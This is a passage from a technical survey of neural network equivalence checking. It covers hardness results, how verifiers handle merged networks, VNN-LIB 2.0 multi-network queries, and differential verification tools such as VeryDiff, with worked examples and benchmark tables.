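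Equivalence checking is hard even when all the weights are 0, ±1 or ±2 and the second hidden layer has only one neuron. If the networks in these hard instances differ at all, their outputs differ by at least 1/(n + 1) on some input, so the difficulty doesn't come from tiny differences that a solver might overlook.

The same networks give a lower bound on running time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that satisfiability with three literals per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. If it is true, no algorithm can check whether two networks, each with two hidden layers and n inputs, are equal in time 2^o(n), where o(n) is any quantity that grows more slowly than n.

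### How merging hides the easy case

The comparison neurons add a hidden layer. If N1 and N2 have one hidden layer each, their difference D also has one, but the combined network for the disagreement query has two. A general-purpose verifier must then handle a class of networks that is hard in the worst case, even though adding up the bends would quickly show whether N1 and N2 are equal. When checking two one-layer networks for exact equality, it therefore makes sense to run that test before merging them.

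Leaving out the comparison neurons doesn't help a reachability tool either. The tool would have to check whether N1 − N2 is ever positive and whether N2 − N1 is ever positive, and each of these questions is hard in general. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved three relevant results about networks with one hidden layer and one output:

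- If the network has no biases, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether its output is zero everywhere, and find an input with a nonzero output if there is one.
- For the same networks, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-complete.
- If biases are allowed, deciding whether the output stays at or below a threshold t on an input set S is coNP-hard. This holds for every fixed t and every fixed S that contains an open set, such as a small ball.

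The proof of the second result uses the problem of deciding whether a graph's vertices can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The edge weights are integers and may be negative. The network has one input xᵢ per vertex and outputs the sum of w·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, where w is the weight of the edge between i and j. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Froese and colleagues show that if any input gives a positive output, some input of only 0s and 1s does too.

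The third result means a simple input set doesn't make the threshold question easy. Earlier hardness proofs used a particular box or many outputs.

### Tolerances make the shallow case harder

For networks with one hidden layer, checking exact equality on a box takes polynomial time, but checking equivalence within δ on the same box is coNP-complete, even though it is the looser requirement.

This follows from the graph construction. Let φ be the graph network. For any box centred on 0, we can compute a number M > 0, for instance from the sizes of the weights, such that φ never falls below −M on the box. The network δ + (2δ/M)·φ(x) then never falls below −δ on the box, so it is equivalent within δ to a network that always outputs 0 exactly when φ is never positive there. Since φ has no biases, scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, so if φ is positive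 anywhere, it is positive somewhere in the box. An efficient check for equivalence within δ would therefore solve the graph problem efficiently.

The contrast arises because an equality check can stop at the first bend that doesn't cancel. A check with a tolerance allows such bends, so it has to determine how high the function rises when they all act together.

### Deep networks with a single input

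All the hard networks above have many inputs. A controller may have only a few, and a shallow network with few inputs has a manageable number of affine pieces. Depth removes this advantage. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1, four neurons per layer, and any number of layers.

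With one input, the network must read all the truth values from a single number. The paper writes that number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The unused digits 0 and 2 leave gaps between the valid codes. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't jump from one value to another, but it can change gradually inside a gap. The network reads one digit at a time and records which clauses are false.

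Rejecting numbers that are not valid codes is harder. The idealised test repeatedly applies a function that removes the leading digit if it is 1 or 3 and returns 1 otherwise. After n rounds, the result is 0 only for the 2ⁿ valid codes. This function is discontinuous, so Bournez and colleagues replace it with a continuous version that two neurons per layer can compute. The continuous version also accepts some invalid numbers, but only those very close to a shorter code, and a further group of neurons rounds these to a valid code. The fourth neuron in each layer carries the result of the test to the end.

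The finished network M never outputs a negative number. If the formula is satisfiable, M is 0 for some input in [0, 1]. If not, M is at least ½ on the whole interval. The network ReLU(1 − 2M) therefore reaches 1 if the formula is satisfiable and is 0 on the whole interval otherwise. So deciding whether a network N of width 4 satisfies |N(x)| ≤ τ for every x in [0, 1] is coNP-complete, for example with τ = ½. This is equivalence checking within τ for networks with one input, where the second network always outputs 0.

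The example also shows that even a rough estimate of the largest gap is hard to compute. The largest gap in the example is either 0 or 1, so any method that estimates it with an error below ½ would decide satisfiability.

The problem is easy at width 1, because each network computes a monotone function with polynomially many affine pieces, and an algorithm can compare two such networks piece by piece. Bournez and colleagues leave widths 2 and 3 open for inputs in [0, 1]. Merging two width-1 networks produces a network of width 2, so this is another case where an easy pair no longer looks easy once merged.

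### Smooth activation functions

Activation patterns work as certificates for ReLU networks because fixing the pattern makes the network affine. This method fails for the sigmoid function, eˣ/(eˣ + 1), and tanh, which are not linear on any interval. For networks that use them, it is not even clear whether exact verification is decidable, meaning whether some algorithm always finishes with the right answer.

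Isac and colleagues connect this to a question that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. He asked whether an algorithm can decide the truth of any statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison, the exponential function, "for all" and "there exists". Such an algorithm exists for statements without the exponential function, but not for statements that can use the sine function and the constants π and log 2 as well as the exponential function. Tarski's question was still open when their paper appeared in 2023.

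Their theorem covers networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a less common function defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). Exact verification of these networks is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

One direction is a matter of rewriting. The equation y = sigmoid(x) means the same as (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, and similar equations describe the other functions. An algorithm for Tarski's problem could therefore answer every verification query. For the other direction, the proof has to recover logarithms and multiplication from the activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

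ln x = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x),

because the unwanted terms ln(1 − x) and ln(1 + x) cancel. Logarithms turn products into sums, which gives multiplication. An earlier theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie then reduces Tarski's problem to statements that a verification query can express.

The second direction depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the paper proves only that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make exact verification decidable. A negative answer would not rule out decidability.

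The same is true of equivalence checking, because the comparison neurons are ordinary ReLUs and the translations in both directions still work. The one known exception is sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, for which Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is decidable. The difference of two such networks also has one hidden layer, so an algorithm that works directly on the difference can decide whether the gap ever reaches δ.

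Allowing a small numerical error makes the general problem decidable. Isac and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reachability with an error tolerance is NP-complete for all Lipschitz-continuous activation functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh have this property. With this tolerance, an input can serve as the certificate because rounding it changes the output only slightly, so polynomially many digits are enough.

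The tolerance τ must allow either answer in borderline cases. Isac and colleagues phrase the question as whether the output can reach −τ instead of 0, but if that is the only change, adjusting the output bias turns it back into the exact problem. When either answer is allowed, an algorithm checking two sigmoid networks with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0.001 reports either that the gap between their outputs stays below 0.1 everywhere or that some input has a gap of at least 0.099. If the largest gap is 0.0995, both statements are true and the algorithm may return either.

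## What existing verifiers can do with the combined network

The hardness results describe the worst case. In practice, verifiers settle many queries on networks far too large for a case-by-case search. Most of these tools are designed for a single network, so they need no new algorithm once N1 and N2 are in one file. The user gives the tool that file, an input set and a condition on the output. What the answer proves about equivalence depends on the tool's method.

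### Methods and what their answers mean

Reachable-set tools push the input set through the network, layer by layer, and return a set that contains every possible output. If the output is the difference D = y1 − y2 and the returned set lies between −δ and δ, the networks are equivalent within δ. An exact tool splits the set whenever a ReLU is active for some inputs in it and inactive for others, so any piece that extends outside this range contains real counterexamples. An approximate tool is faster, but its set may include outputs the network can't produce, so if the set extends outside the range, the answer is "unknown".

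Many of these tools use zonotopes, which describe each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared parameters between −1 and 1. On [0, 1], one parameter a is enough, with x = 0.5 + 0.5a. N1 then outputs 0.5 + 0.5a and N2′ outputs 0.45 + 0.45a. The difference is 0.05 + 0.05a, which gives the exact range, 0 to 0.1. Computing the two output ranges separately, 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.9, would show only that the gap is at most 1. Star sets also allow linear constraints on the parameters, so they can exactly describe what remains after a split.

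Among the tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, while nnenum and NNV use star sets. NNV can also construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property. For a compressed network, this set would contain the inputs on which it deviates from the original.

Constraint solvers take a logical formula with variables for the neurons and two cases for each ReLU. They don't need a merged network, because the formulas for N1 and N2 can share input variables. Adding the condition that the outputs differ gives the disagreement query. An UNSAT result proves equivalence, and a SAT result comes with a counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, works like a solver for logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of active and inactive neurons is impossible, it records the conflict and avoids repeating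 it.

An integer programming solver can maximise D, then −D, subject to the ReLU constraints from the earlier section. If both maxima are at most δ, the networks are equivalent within δ. The solver keeps an upper bound on each maximum while it runs, so it can stop each maximisation as soon as the bound falls to δ.

α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2025, is built around branch and bound. It uses a graphics processor to compute upper and lower bounds on the output. If the bounds don't settle the query, it splits the input set or fixes a neuron as active or inactive, and computes tighter bounds for each part. An UNSAT answer means it has ruled out every part. For N1 and N2 on [−1, 1], one split at x = 0 would be enough. No ReLU switches inside either half, so the bounds are exact and D is 0 on both.

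Counterexample search can only disprove equivalence. NNV tests a fixed number of random inputs before it computes any sets. SobolBox spreads its samples evenly over the input set and then improves the most promising ones.

Marabou, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN don't accept strict inequalities, according to the documentation of CAISAR, a platform that passes specifications to several verifiers. CAISAR therefore treats them as non-strict, which its developers acknowledge is incorrect in general. If a user writes "y1 < y2 or y1 > y2" to express disagreement, CAISAR converts it to "y1 ≤ y2 or y1 ≥ y2", which is true on every input, so disagreement queries for these tools need the fixed tolerance described earlier.

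### Joining two formulas in Z3

In 2022, Eleftheriadis and colleagues used the constraint-solving approach with Z3 on a laptop. Z3 took 2.5 seconds to prove that a digit classifier with 7,960 parameters was equivalent to itself, and just under eight minutes for one with 1.6 million. The time grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters, which suggests that Z3 spent most of it reading and simplifying the formula and very little searching.

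Different networks were much harder. The team trained small networks to detect three consecutive ones in a 10-bit vector, and compared networks with one hidden layer to networks with two. Z3 had ten minutes for each query. These are the results for five of the eight pairs:

| Hidden neurons | Any difference? | Total gap above 5? | Largest gap above 10? | Different class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 + 5 | SAT, 0.04 s | UNSAT, 35 s | UNSAT, 48 s | SAT, 0.2 s |
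| 35 and 15 + 15 | SAT, 0.1 s | UNSAT, 385 s | UNSAT, 531 s | UNSAT, 182 s |
| 50 and 20 + 20 | SAT, 0.2 s | SAT, 245 s | timeout | SAT, 86 s |
| 150 and 40 + 40 | SAT, 0.5 s | timeout | out of memory | SAT, 450 s |
| 300 and 60 + 60 | SAT, 1.1 s | timeout | timeout | timeout |

Z3 proved nothing about any pair with more than 65 hidden neurons in total. A 10-bit vector has only 1,024 possible values, so a computer can run both networks on all of them almost instantly. However, the encoding lets each input take any real value between its bounds, which makes the query much harder than comparing the networks on the bit vectors alone.

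On handwritten digits, Z3 found inputs with a total gap above 5 for all five pairs, in 16 to 120 seconds. These counterexamples may be less worrying than they sound, because if the input set contains every 28 × 28 grid of grey values, nearly all of it looks like noise, and there is no reason to expect two good classifiers to agree on noise.

One experiment compared the digit classifier, which has 7,960 parameters, with copies in which a few weights had been changed. With one weight changed, Z3 proved in 30 seconds that the total gap never exceeds 5, but it could not settle top-1 equivalence in ten minutes. With two changed, it timed out on every query. Yet the classifier has only ten hidden neurons, and changing two weights can affect at most two of them. The pair therefore has at most 12 different ReLUs and 4,096 activation patterns, which is manageable for a tool that detects identical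 neurons.

Part of the problem is the size of the encoding. The formula for two copies of this classifier had 32,424 variables, while one variable for each input, weighted sum, ReLU value and output would come to 844. Eleftheriadis and colleagues list two tasks as future work: removing unnecessary variables, and composing the two networks in parallel so that tools such as Reluplex and α,β-CROWN can check them.

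### Following one input set through both networks

Teuber and colleagues considered merging in 2021 and decided against it, because the larger matrices and the padding would cancel out the savings from compression. Their tool NNEquiv sends the input set through the two networks in turn. For N1 and N2 on [−2, 2], the exact version of this method works as follows:

1. N1's neurons switch at 0, so the tool splits the interval there. N1 outputs −x on [−2, 0] and x on [0, 2].
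2. The tool goes back to the input, takes only the piece [−2, 0], and sends it through N2. The neuron ReLU(x + 1) switches at −1, which gives two smaller pieces. N2 outputs 1 on [−2, −1] and −x on [−1, 0].
3. On each final piece, both outputs are affine functions of the same x, so the tool can maximise the gap directly. On [−2, −1] the gap is −x − 1, which reaches 1 at x = −2. The networks are not equivalent.

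The final pieces are the same overlapping regions that an exact tool would find in the merged network, so this method avoids the large matrices but not the growth in the number of cases.

The exact version took 54,390 seconds, about 15 hours, for nine pairs of networks. The team then replaced many of the splits with approximations and split further only where the proof failed, which reduced the total to 2,489 seconds. Simpler linear programs and a better rule for when to start approximating reduced it to 1,553 seconds. A rule that always split as deeply as the hardest earlier case took 19,191 seconds, while a simulated run given the right depth in advance took 635. These speedups are probably larger than they would be on arbitrary pairs, since the team chose input regions that were hard for the exact version.

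They also compared NNEquiv with MILPEquiv, an earlier tool that encodes both networks in one integer program without building a merged network. Four pairs each consisted of an ACAS Xu network and either a retrained copy or a smaller network trained to imitate it, with δ = 0.05. NNEquiv finished each in 85 to 327 seconds. MILPEquiv hit the three-hour limit on three of them and took 320 seconds on the fourth. MILPEquiv was faster on four of five pairs of networks that classify 8 × 8 pixel images of digits. The team suspects that the number of inputs explains this, because NNEquiv's linear programming solver was about ten times slower with 64 inputs than with five.

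NNEquiv was clearly better than MILPEquiv at finding counterexamples. The test used 900 small regions, each centred on an input where the two networks were known to disagree. With two minutes per region, NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890 regions and MILPEquiv in 305. An integer programming solver first has to find values that satisfy all the ReLU constraints at once, whereas path enumeration gets such values automatically from the sets it propagates.

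### Repairing a compressed network

The compression repair described earlier is one of the few early experiments that built an explicit merged network. Mo and colleagues computed the range of D using ImageStars. An ImageStar is a star set of images, each equal to a central image plus a weighted combination of other images, with linear constraints on the weights.

Each round of the repair recomputes the largest differences and retrains the compressed network on its shifted outputs for three epochs (passes over the data). The repair stops when the differences have shrunk to two thirds of their original size, or after ten rounds. The team tried shifting the outputs by 1/2, 1/5, 1/10 and 1/20 of the differences, and all four restored the original accuracy. They did not train directly on the original network's outputs because they expected overfitting.

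It is unclear how much the reachable sets contributed, because the paper doesn't compare the method with ordinary retraining on labelled digits, which might also have restored the accuracy. As written, the update rule can also change a score in the wrong direction, because it adds a fraction of the largest signed value of N1 − N2 to each score. If this difference ranges from −0.8 to 0.1 for some digit, the compressed network's score is mostly too high, yet the rule raises it further. The computed differences give a guarantee only for regions around ten images, and the paper doesn't state how large these regions are.

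### What current tools can handle

The timings from 2021 and 2022 are a poor guide to today's limits. The 2025 competition had benchmarks with up to 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN supports convolutions, attention layers and skip connections, so it can take a network merged from two of unequal depth without padding.

Parameter counts can be misleading, however. In the benchmark with 138 million parameters, the easiest queries let only one pixel vary. The two vision transformers in the ViT benchmark had fewer than 80,000 parameters each because its designers greatly reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible.

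The competition shows that single-network verifiers have improved greatly, but none of the 25 benchmarks compared two trained networks, so it doesn't measure how well these verifiers handle a merged pair.

### Two copies of one network

The same construction can compare a network with itself on two different inputs. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) uses it to check fairness. Here, a classifier is fair if it makes the same decision for any two people whose features each differ by no more than a set amount, which can be zero for every feature except a sensitive one such as gender.

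Khedr and Shoukry's "product network" contains two copies of the classifier. Each copy has its own input, so even the first layer's matrix is block-diagonal. A final layer uses two ReLUs to compute the absolute difference between the two decisions, like the comparison neurons. They then use an existing verifier, PeregriNN, to search for an unfair pair. Their description leaves out a practical difficulty, which is that a decision jumps from 0 to 1 and no ReLU network can compute a jump. A verifier can instead look for two similar inputs, one with a score above the decision threshold and the other with a score below it.

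Khedr and Shoukry also use the product network in training. They compute an upper bound on the difference between the two scores and penalise the classifier for a large bound. They report that this improved fairness by up to 96% with little loss of accuracy on four public datasets about topics such as income and criminal records. As they note, a bound of zero guarantees fairness, but this is of little use because the bound covers all pairs of people in the input set, including dissimilar ones, so it can reach zero only if the classifier gives everyone in the set the same score.

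Global robustness is a similar property, which requires any two nearby inputs to get the same class. No useful classifier strictly satisfies it, since two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires agreement only if the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs. The paper puts two copies of the network side by side and checks them with Marabou, a verifier based on constraint solving.

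Confidence here means the largest output of softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. Marabou could not handle softmax, so the team replaced it with a linear approximation and proved a bound on the error. With two classes, the approximation would be unnecessary, because a confidence above 0.9 means that one score exceeds the other by more than ln 9, or about 2.2, which is a linear condition. With more classes, the confidence depends on all the scores. The team also used binary search to find the lowest confidence above which a network is robust.

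These checks differ from equivalence checking in one technical respect. The two inputs are separate but linked by conditions such as |x − x′| ≤ 0.1, so the input set is no longer a box. A few extra neurons before the copies can solve this problem. The new network has the inputs x and e, with e between −0.1 and 0.1, and the second copy receives x + e. If x + e might leave the input set [−1, 1], two ReLUs can clip it:

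x′ = −1 + ReLU(x + e + 1) − ReLU(x + e − 1).

For x + e = 1.05, this gives −1 + 2.05 − 0.05 = 1. The inputs x and e now have simple bounds, and every allowed pair (x, x′) corresponds to some choice of x and e. For N1, a verifier would find that the two outputs never differ by more than 0.1.

### Two controllers for the same plant

A controller reads the state of a physical system (the plant) and decides what to do next. If a compressed controller replaces the original, small differences in its decisions lead to different states, which lead to different later decisions. A bound on how much the two controllers' outputs differ for a single input is therefore only a first step toward bounding how far the two systems diverge over time.

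Suppose the state changes from x to 0.5x + 0.2u, where u is the controller's output, and compare the controllers N1 and N2′ on [−1, 1]. For the same state, their outputs differ by at most 0.1. For two different states, N2′'s outputs differ by at most the distance between the states, because its slope is never steeper than 1. If the two systems are a distance d apart, one step later they are at most

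0.5d + 0.2(d + 0.1) = 0.7d + 0.02

apart. Starting from the same state, the distance never exceeds 0.02/0.3, or about 0.067. If the plant has 0.9 in place of 0.5, the factor becomes 1.1 and the bound grows at every step. It is already 0.32 after ten steps, so the same pair of controllers may be interchangeable in one plant and not in the other.

A more precise method includes the plant in the merged network. If the plant's behaviour is linear or described by another ReLU network, the whole control loop can be unrolled into one large network, with a copy of both controllers for every time step. One of the 2025 benchmarks did something similar for a single controller. It used a small ReLU network trained to imitate a quadrotor's dynamics, so that the controller and the simulated aircraft formed a single ReLU network. Any guarantee from such a check holds for the simulated aircraft, and applies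 to the real one only as far as the imitation is accurate.

### Moving the property into the network

Users often add layers to a network because their verifier or its file format can't express the property they want to check. In the ml4acopf benchmark, a network predicts how to run a power grid. The grid's constraints involve sines and cosines, which the competition's specification language didn't support, so the designers added a second part to the network that computes how much a prediction violates each constraint.

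The benchmark LinearizeNN comes closest to equivalence checking. In it, a verifier checks whether a neural network that steers an aircraft on a taxiway stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear model. This is equivalence within a tolerance, with the linear model as the second network. The specification language could not relate outputs to inputs, so the designers used a skip connection to carry the inputs to the end of the network and added a linear layer there to compute the linear model's output.

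DNNV compiles a property written by the user into extra layers and passes the result to one of nine verifiers, including Reluplex, Marabou and nnenum. These layers serve the same purpose as the neurons in Theorem 3, and users don't have to write them by hand for each verifier. However, DNNV requires Python 3.9 or older, and those versions no longer receive updates.

Several of the projects described so far compare two networks without ever merging them:

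| Work | How it combines the networks | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| Eleftheriadis and colleagues | joined formulas | Z3 |
| MILPEquiv | joined integer constraints | integer programming solver |
| Teuber and colleagues | one input set sent through both in turn | path enumeration |
| Mo and colleagues | explicit merged network | reachable sets |
| Khedr and Shoukry | explicit merged network with two copies | PeregriNN |
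| Athavale and colleagues | two copies side by side | Marabou |

### From merged files to VNN-LIB 2.0

A standard verifier needs one file for the network, usually in ONNX, a common format for trained models, and another for the query, in VNN-LIB. In VNN-LIB 1.0, variables starting with X stand for the network's inputs and variables starting with Y for its outputs. A query file has no way to name a network, so users work around this by merging the ONNX files first.

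Roy and colleagues raise two objections to this workaround. First, the solver can no longer share bounds between copies of the same network. If it derives that a neuron never exceeds 3 on the input set, the bound holds in both copies, but the solver treats the two neurons in the merged file as unrelated and has to derive the bound twice. Second, the file being verified is not the file that runs in the product. If the merging script drops a bias or reorders the outputs, the solver may prove something about a network that nobody uses. This objection mainly concerns proofs, because a counterexample is easy to confirm on the original networks.

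Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the version that removes this limit on 14 December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in 2026. Leaving out the line with the version number, the disagreement query for N1 and N2 on [−1, 1] could look like this:

```
(declare-network N1
  (declare-input X1 real [1])
  (declare-output Y1 real [1]))

(declare-network N2
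  (isomorphic-to N1)
  (declare-input X2 real [1])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1]))

(assert (>= X1[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X1[0] 1.0))
(assert (== X1[0] X2[0]))
(assert (!= Y1[0] Y2[0]))
```

Each network declares its own input, so the third assertion has to make the inputs equal. To allow a tolerance of 0.1, the user would replace the last assertion with the condition that Y1 − Y2 or Y2 − Y1 is greater than 0.1.

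The keyword "isomorphic-to" declares that the two networks have the same structure but different weights, as after retraining or quantization. The solver can then match up their neurons and reuse what it has learned about one network on the other. The keyword "equal-to" declares two uses of the same model file, as needed for a fairness or robustness check. Roy and colleagues illustrate it with a network f that has ten inputs and two outputs, and a second declaration, f-copy, with its own variables but the same model. Both keywords are optional, so a query can also compare networks with different structures.

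Some rules of the new standard make some networks harder to compare. Isomorphic networks may use different number formats, but both sides of an assertion must use the same format, and the standard doesn't convert between formats. If the original network outputs 32-bit floating-point numbers and the quantized one outputs 8-bit integers, the user can't directly assert that they differ. Declaring everything as "real" avoids the problem because the solver may then treat both networks as functions on the real numbers. However, the proof then no longer covers rounding. The model files must also use the same version of the ONNX operator set, or the solver should report an error. This could affect anyone who compares a new model with one exported years earlier.

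A solver can support the standard without accepting queries that involve several networks. It can use a common set of commands to report that it handles only single-network queries, and reject the rest. Roy and colleagues introduced this option so that developers could switch to version 2.0 without first adding all its features. To make the switch easier, Daggitt's team published ready-made parsers, which ran 2 to 1,000 times as fast as those in some existing solvers, and offered to help with upgrades.

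Roy and colleagues write that the teams behind several leading solvers have committed to version 2.0, but they don't name the solvers. VNN-LIB maintains a public database that users can search for a solver that fits their query. It installs each registered solver and records which kinds of query the solver reports supporting. If no suitable solver accepts two networks, users can still merge the files by hand.

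## What merging hides, and verifiers that track differences

A merged file contains everything a verifier needs to compare two networks, but it omits the most useful fact about them: one is usually a slightly altered copy of the other. Most verifiers compute bounds on the neurons before searching. In a merged network they do this for each copy separately, and the resulting bounds on the difference can be far too wide, even for two identical networks. Differential verification bounds the difference between corresponding neurons directly, as well as each network's own values.

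### How the copies lose their connection

Intervals are the simplest bounds. For x in [−1, 1], both of N1's hidden neurons lie between 0 and 1, so N1's output lies between 0 and 2. Both of N2's hidden neurons lie between 0 and 2, so its output, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1, lies between −1 and 3. Subtracting these ranges puts N1 − N2 between −3 and 3, although the difference is 0 on the whole interval. For the difference to be −3, x would have to be 0 in N1, 1 in N2's first hidden neuron and −1 in its second, all at the same time. The same calculation for N2 − N2′ gives [−3.9, 4], while the real difference never exceeds 0.1.

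Splitting the input set narrows these ranges slowly. On a piece of width w, intervals put N1 − N2 between −2w and 2w if x is positive, and between −w and w if x is negative. Proving equivalence within 0.01 therefore takes 200 pieces for positive x and 100 for negative x. A tolerance of 0.001 takes 3,000 pieces in total, and no number of pieces proves exact equivalence. The number of pieces multiplies with each added input, so cutting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into 100 parts would give ten billion boxes.

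Zonotopes keep part of the connection through their shared parameters between −1 and 1, also called noise terms. Here x itself can be the first noise term, a. In the earlier comparison on [0, 1], no ReLU switched, so every value was an exact multiple of a plus a constant. On [−1, 1], some ReLUs are undecided, meaning that they are active for some inputs and inactive for others. A zonotope can't follow the bend in ReLU(x), so it encloses the function between two parallel lines, 0.5a and 0.5a + 0.5. It writes this as 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.25b, where the new noise term b gives the position between the lines. Each undecided ReLU adds a noise term of its own:

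N1 = (0.25 + 0.5a + 0.25b) + (0.25 − 0.5a + 0.25c) = 0.5 + 0.25b + 0.25c

N2 = (0.5 + a + 0.5d) − (1 + a) + 1 = 0.5 + 0.5d

Both formulas give the range [0, 1], which is exact for each network. But their difference is 0.25b + 0.25c − 0.5d, which ranges from −1 to 1. All three noise terms depend on x, and the zonotopes don't represent this dependence.

The same thing happens when a network is compared with its own copy. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1. The second neuron is undecided, so each copy gets its own noise term for it. Subtracting the two zonotopes gives a difference between −1 and 1, while tracking the difference gives exactly 0.

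In deeper networks, every layer adds noise terms to each copy, and the errors accumulate. A complete verifier can remove these errors by deciding each neuron in turn, but this requires the search that grows exponentially in the worst case.

A merging script could easily avoid part of the loss by keeping just one copy of the neuron ReLU(x + 1), which N2 and N2′ both contain. Interval analysis would then bound N2 − N2′ between −1.9 and 2 instead of −3.9 and 4. This works only up to the first layer in which the networks differ, because later neurons receive slightly different values even if their weights are the same.

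### Carrying a difference through the layers

Differential verification pairs each neuron of one network with a neuron of the other, then bounds the difference within each pair, layer by layer.

Suppose a layer has the values u in the first network and v in the second, with difference d = u − v. The next layer multiplies u by the weights W and adds the biases b, while the second network uses W′ and b′. Since Wu = Wd + Wv, the difference between the two weighted sums is

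(Wu + b) − (W′v + b′) = Wd + (W − W′)v + (b − b′).

The first term is the difference inherited from the previous layer, and the other two come from changes to this layer's weights and biases. If compression changed the weights only slightly, W − W′ is small, and so is the new contribution. The middle term also contains v, so the tool needs bounds on the second network's own values.

Each pair of neurons then applies ReLU to its weighted sums, p and q. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, and it never grows faster than its input, so ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) always lies between 0 and p − q. ReLU can therefore shrink the difference but not enlarge it. The difference stays the same if both neurons are active and becomes 0 if both are inactive.

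For N2 and N2′ on [−1, 1], the calculation takes three steps:

| Step | First pair of neurons | Second pair of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Difference before ReLU | 2x − 1.9x = 0.1x, in [−0.1, 0.1] | (x + 1) − (x + 1) = 0 |
| Difference after ReLU | in [−0.1, 0.1] | 0 |
| Contribution to N2 − N2′ | in [−0.1, 0.1] | 0 |

The result, [−0.1, 0.1], proves equivalence within 0.1 without any splits. The true range is [0, 0.1], so the lower bound is loose, but 0.1 is still the smallest correct tolerance.

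This calculation used intervals, which discard how each difference depends on x. That dependence matters when two terms in the next layer's formula could cancel. Teuber and colleagues (2024) therefore use three zonotopes with shared noise terms, one for each network and one for the difference between them. The last one, which they call a differential zonotope, starts at 0 because both networks receive the same input.

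At a ReLU, each neuron of a pair can be always active, always inactive or undecided, which makes nine combinations. In six of them, the tool can write the new difference with the terms it already has. For example, if the second neuron is always inactive, the difference is the first neuron's value. In the other three, one neuron is undecided and the other is undecided or always active, and the tool adds a noise term. The first pair in the table becomes 0.05a + 0.05e, where e is the new term. Its range is still [−0.1, 0.1], but the tool can now use its dependence on a in later layers.

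### Why the neurons must correspond

N1 and N2 have the same shape, so a tool can pair their neurons by position, but the paired neurons have little in common. Interval bounds put the difference between ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) in [−1, 1], and the difference between ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x + 1) in [−2, 1]. The second neuron's output weight is 1 in N1 and −1 in N2, which adds 2·ReLU(x + 1), a term in [0, 4]. Summing these three intervals and the bias difference of −1 gives [−4, 5], which is wider than the [−3, 3] from bounding the networks separately. Pairing the neurons the other way round gives [−4, 4].

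Differential zonotopes recover some of this. After the ReLUs, they represent the two differences as −0.5a + 0.5b and −0.75 − 1.5a + 0.25c. The changed weight adds 2(1 + a), and the biases subtract 1. The multiples of a cancel, leaving 0.25 + 0.5b + 0.25c, which has the range [−0.5, 1]. Separate zonotopes gave [−1, 1], so tracking the differences tightens the bound a little, but it is still far from 0.

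The order of the neurons can affect a verifier's result as much as their weights do. Swapping N2's two hidden neurons, along with their output weights, doesn't change the function. But a tool that pairs neurons by position then compares ReLU(2x) with ReLU(x + 1), and interval tracking puts the difference between N2 and its reordered copy in [−8, 4]. If the copy keeps the original order, interval tracking gives exactly 0.

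The method therefore suits quantization and retraining, which leave the neurons in place. It also suits pruning if the tool knows which neurons are missing, because it can replace them with neurons that output 0. Both networks need the same number of layers. A distilled network's neurons usually have no natural counterparts in the original. A merged file doesn't record which neurons correspond, but VNN-LIB 2.0's "isomorphic-to" declaration supplies that information.

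### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced differential verification in 2020 with the tool ReluDiff, followed the same year by NeuroDiff. For each pair of neurons, these tools bound the difference from below and above with two linear functions of the input. NeuroDiff uses finer approximations and outperformed ReluDiff. Both can prove that two networks' outputs stay within a tolerance of each other, but not that two classifiers pick the same class. In this early work, they already argued against merging networks, because the approximation errors of two independent copies accumulate.

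Teuber and colleagues built their differential zonotopes into a tool called VeryDiff, published at the TACAS conference in 2025. They had to compare it with NeuroDiff separately because NeuroDiff's code checks only one output, usually the score of the predicted class. On 338 such queries about ACAS Xu networks, NeuroDiff proved 121 and found counterexamples for 79, while VeryDiff proved 169 and found counterexamples for 161. On 1,089 queries about handwritten digits, NeuroDiff proved 410 and found counterexamples for 48, while VeryDiff proved 457 and found counterexamples for 242. On queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff was a median of 43 times faster for ACAS Xu and 4.5 times faster for digits.

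The main comparison covered all outputs. It used 306 ACAS Xu queries with δ = 0.05, where pruning had removed 5% to 30% of the neurons, and 701 digit queries with δ = 1, where it had removed 5%. Each tool had two minutes per query. The table gives the number of proofs, followed by the number of counterexamples:

| Tool | ACAS Xu | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 / 153 | 352 / 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 / 150 | 175 / 110 |
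| Marabou | 110 / 109 | 10 / 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 / 142 | 0 / 103 |
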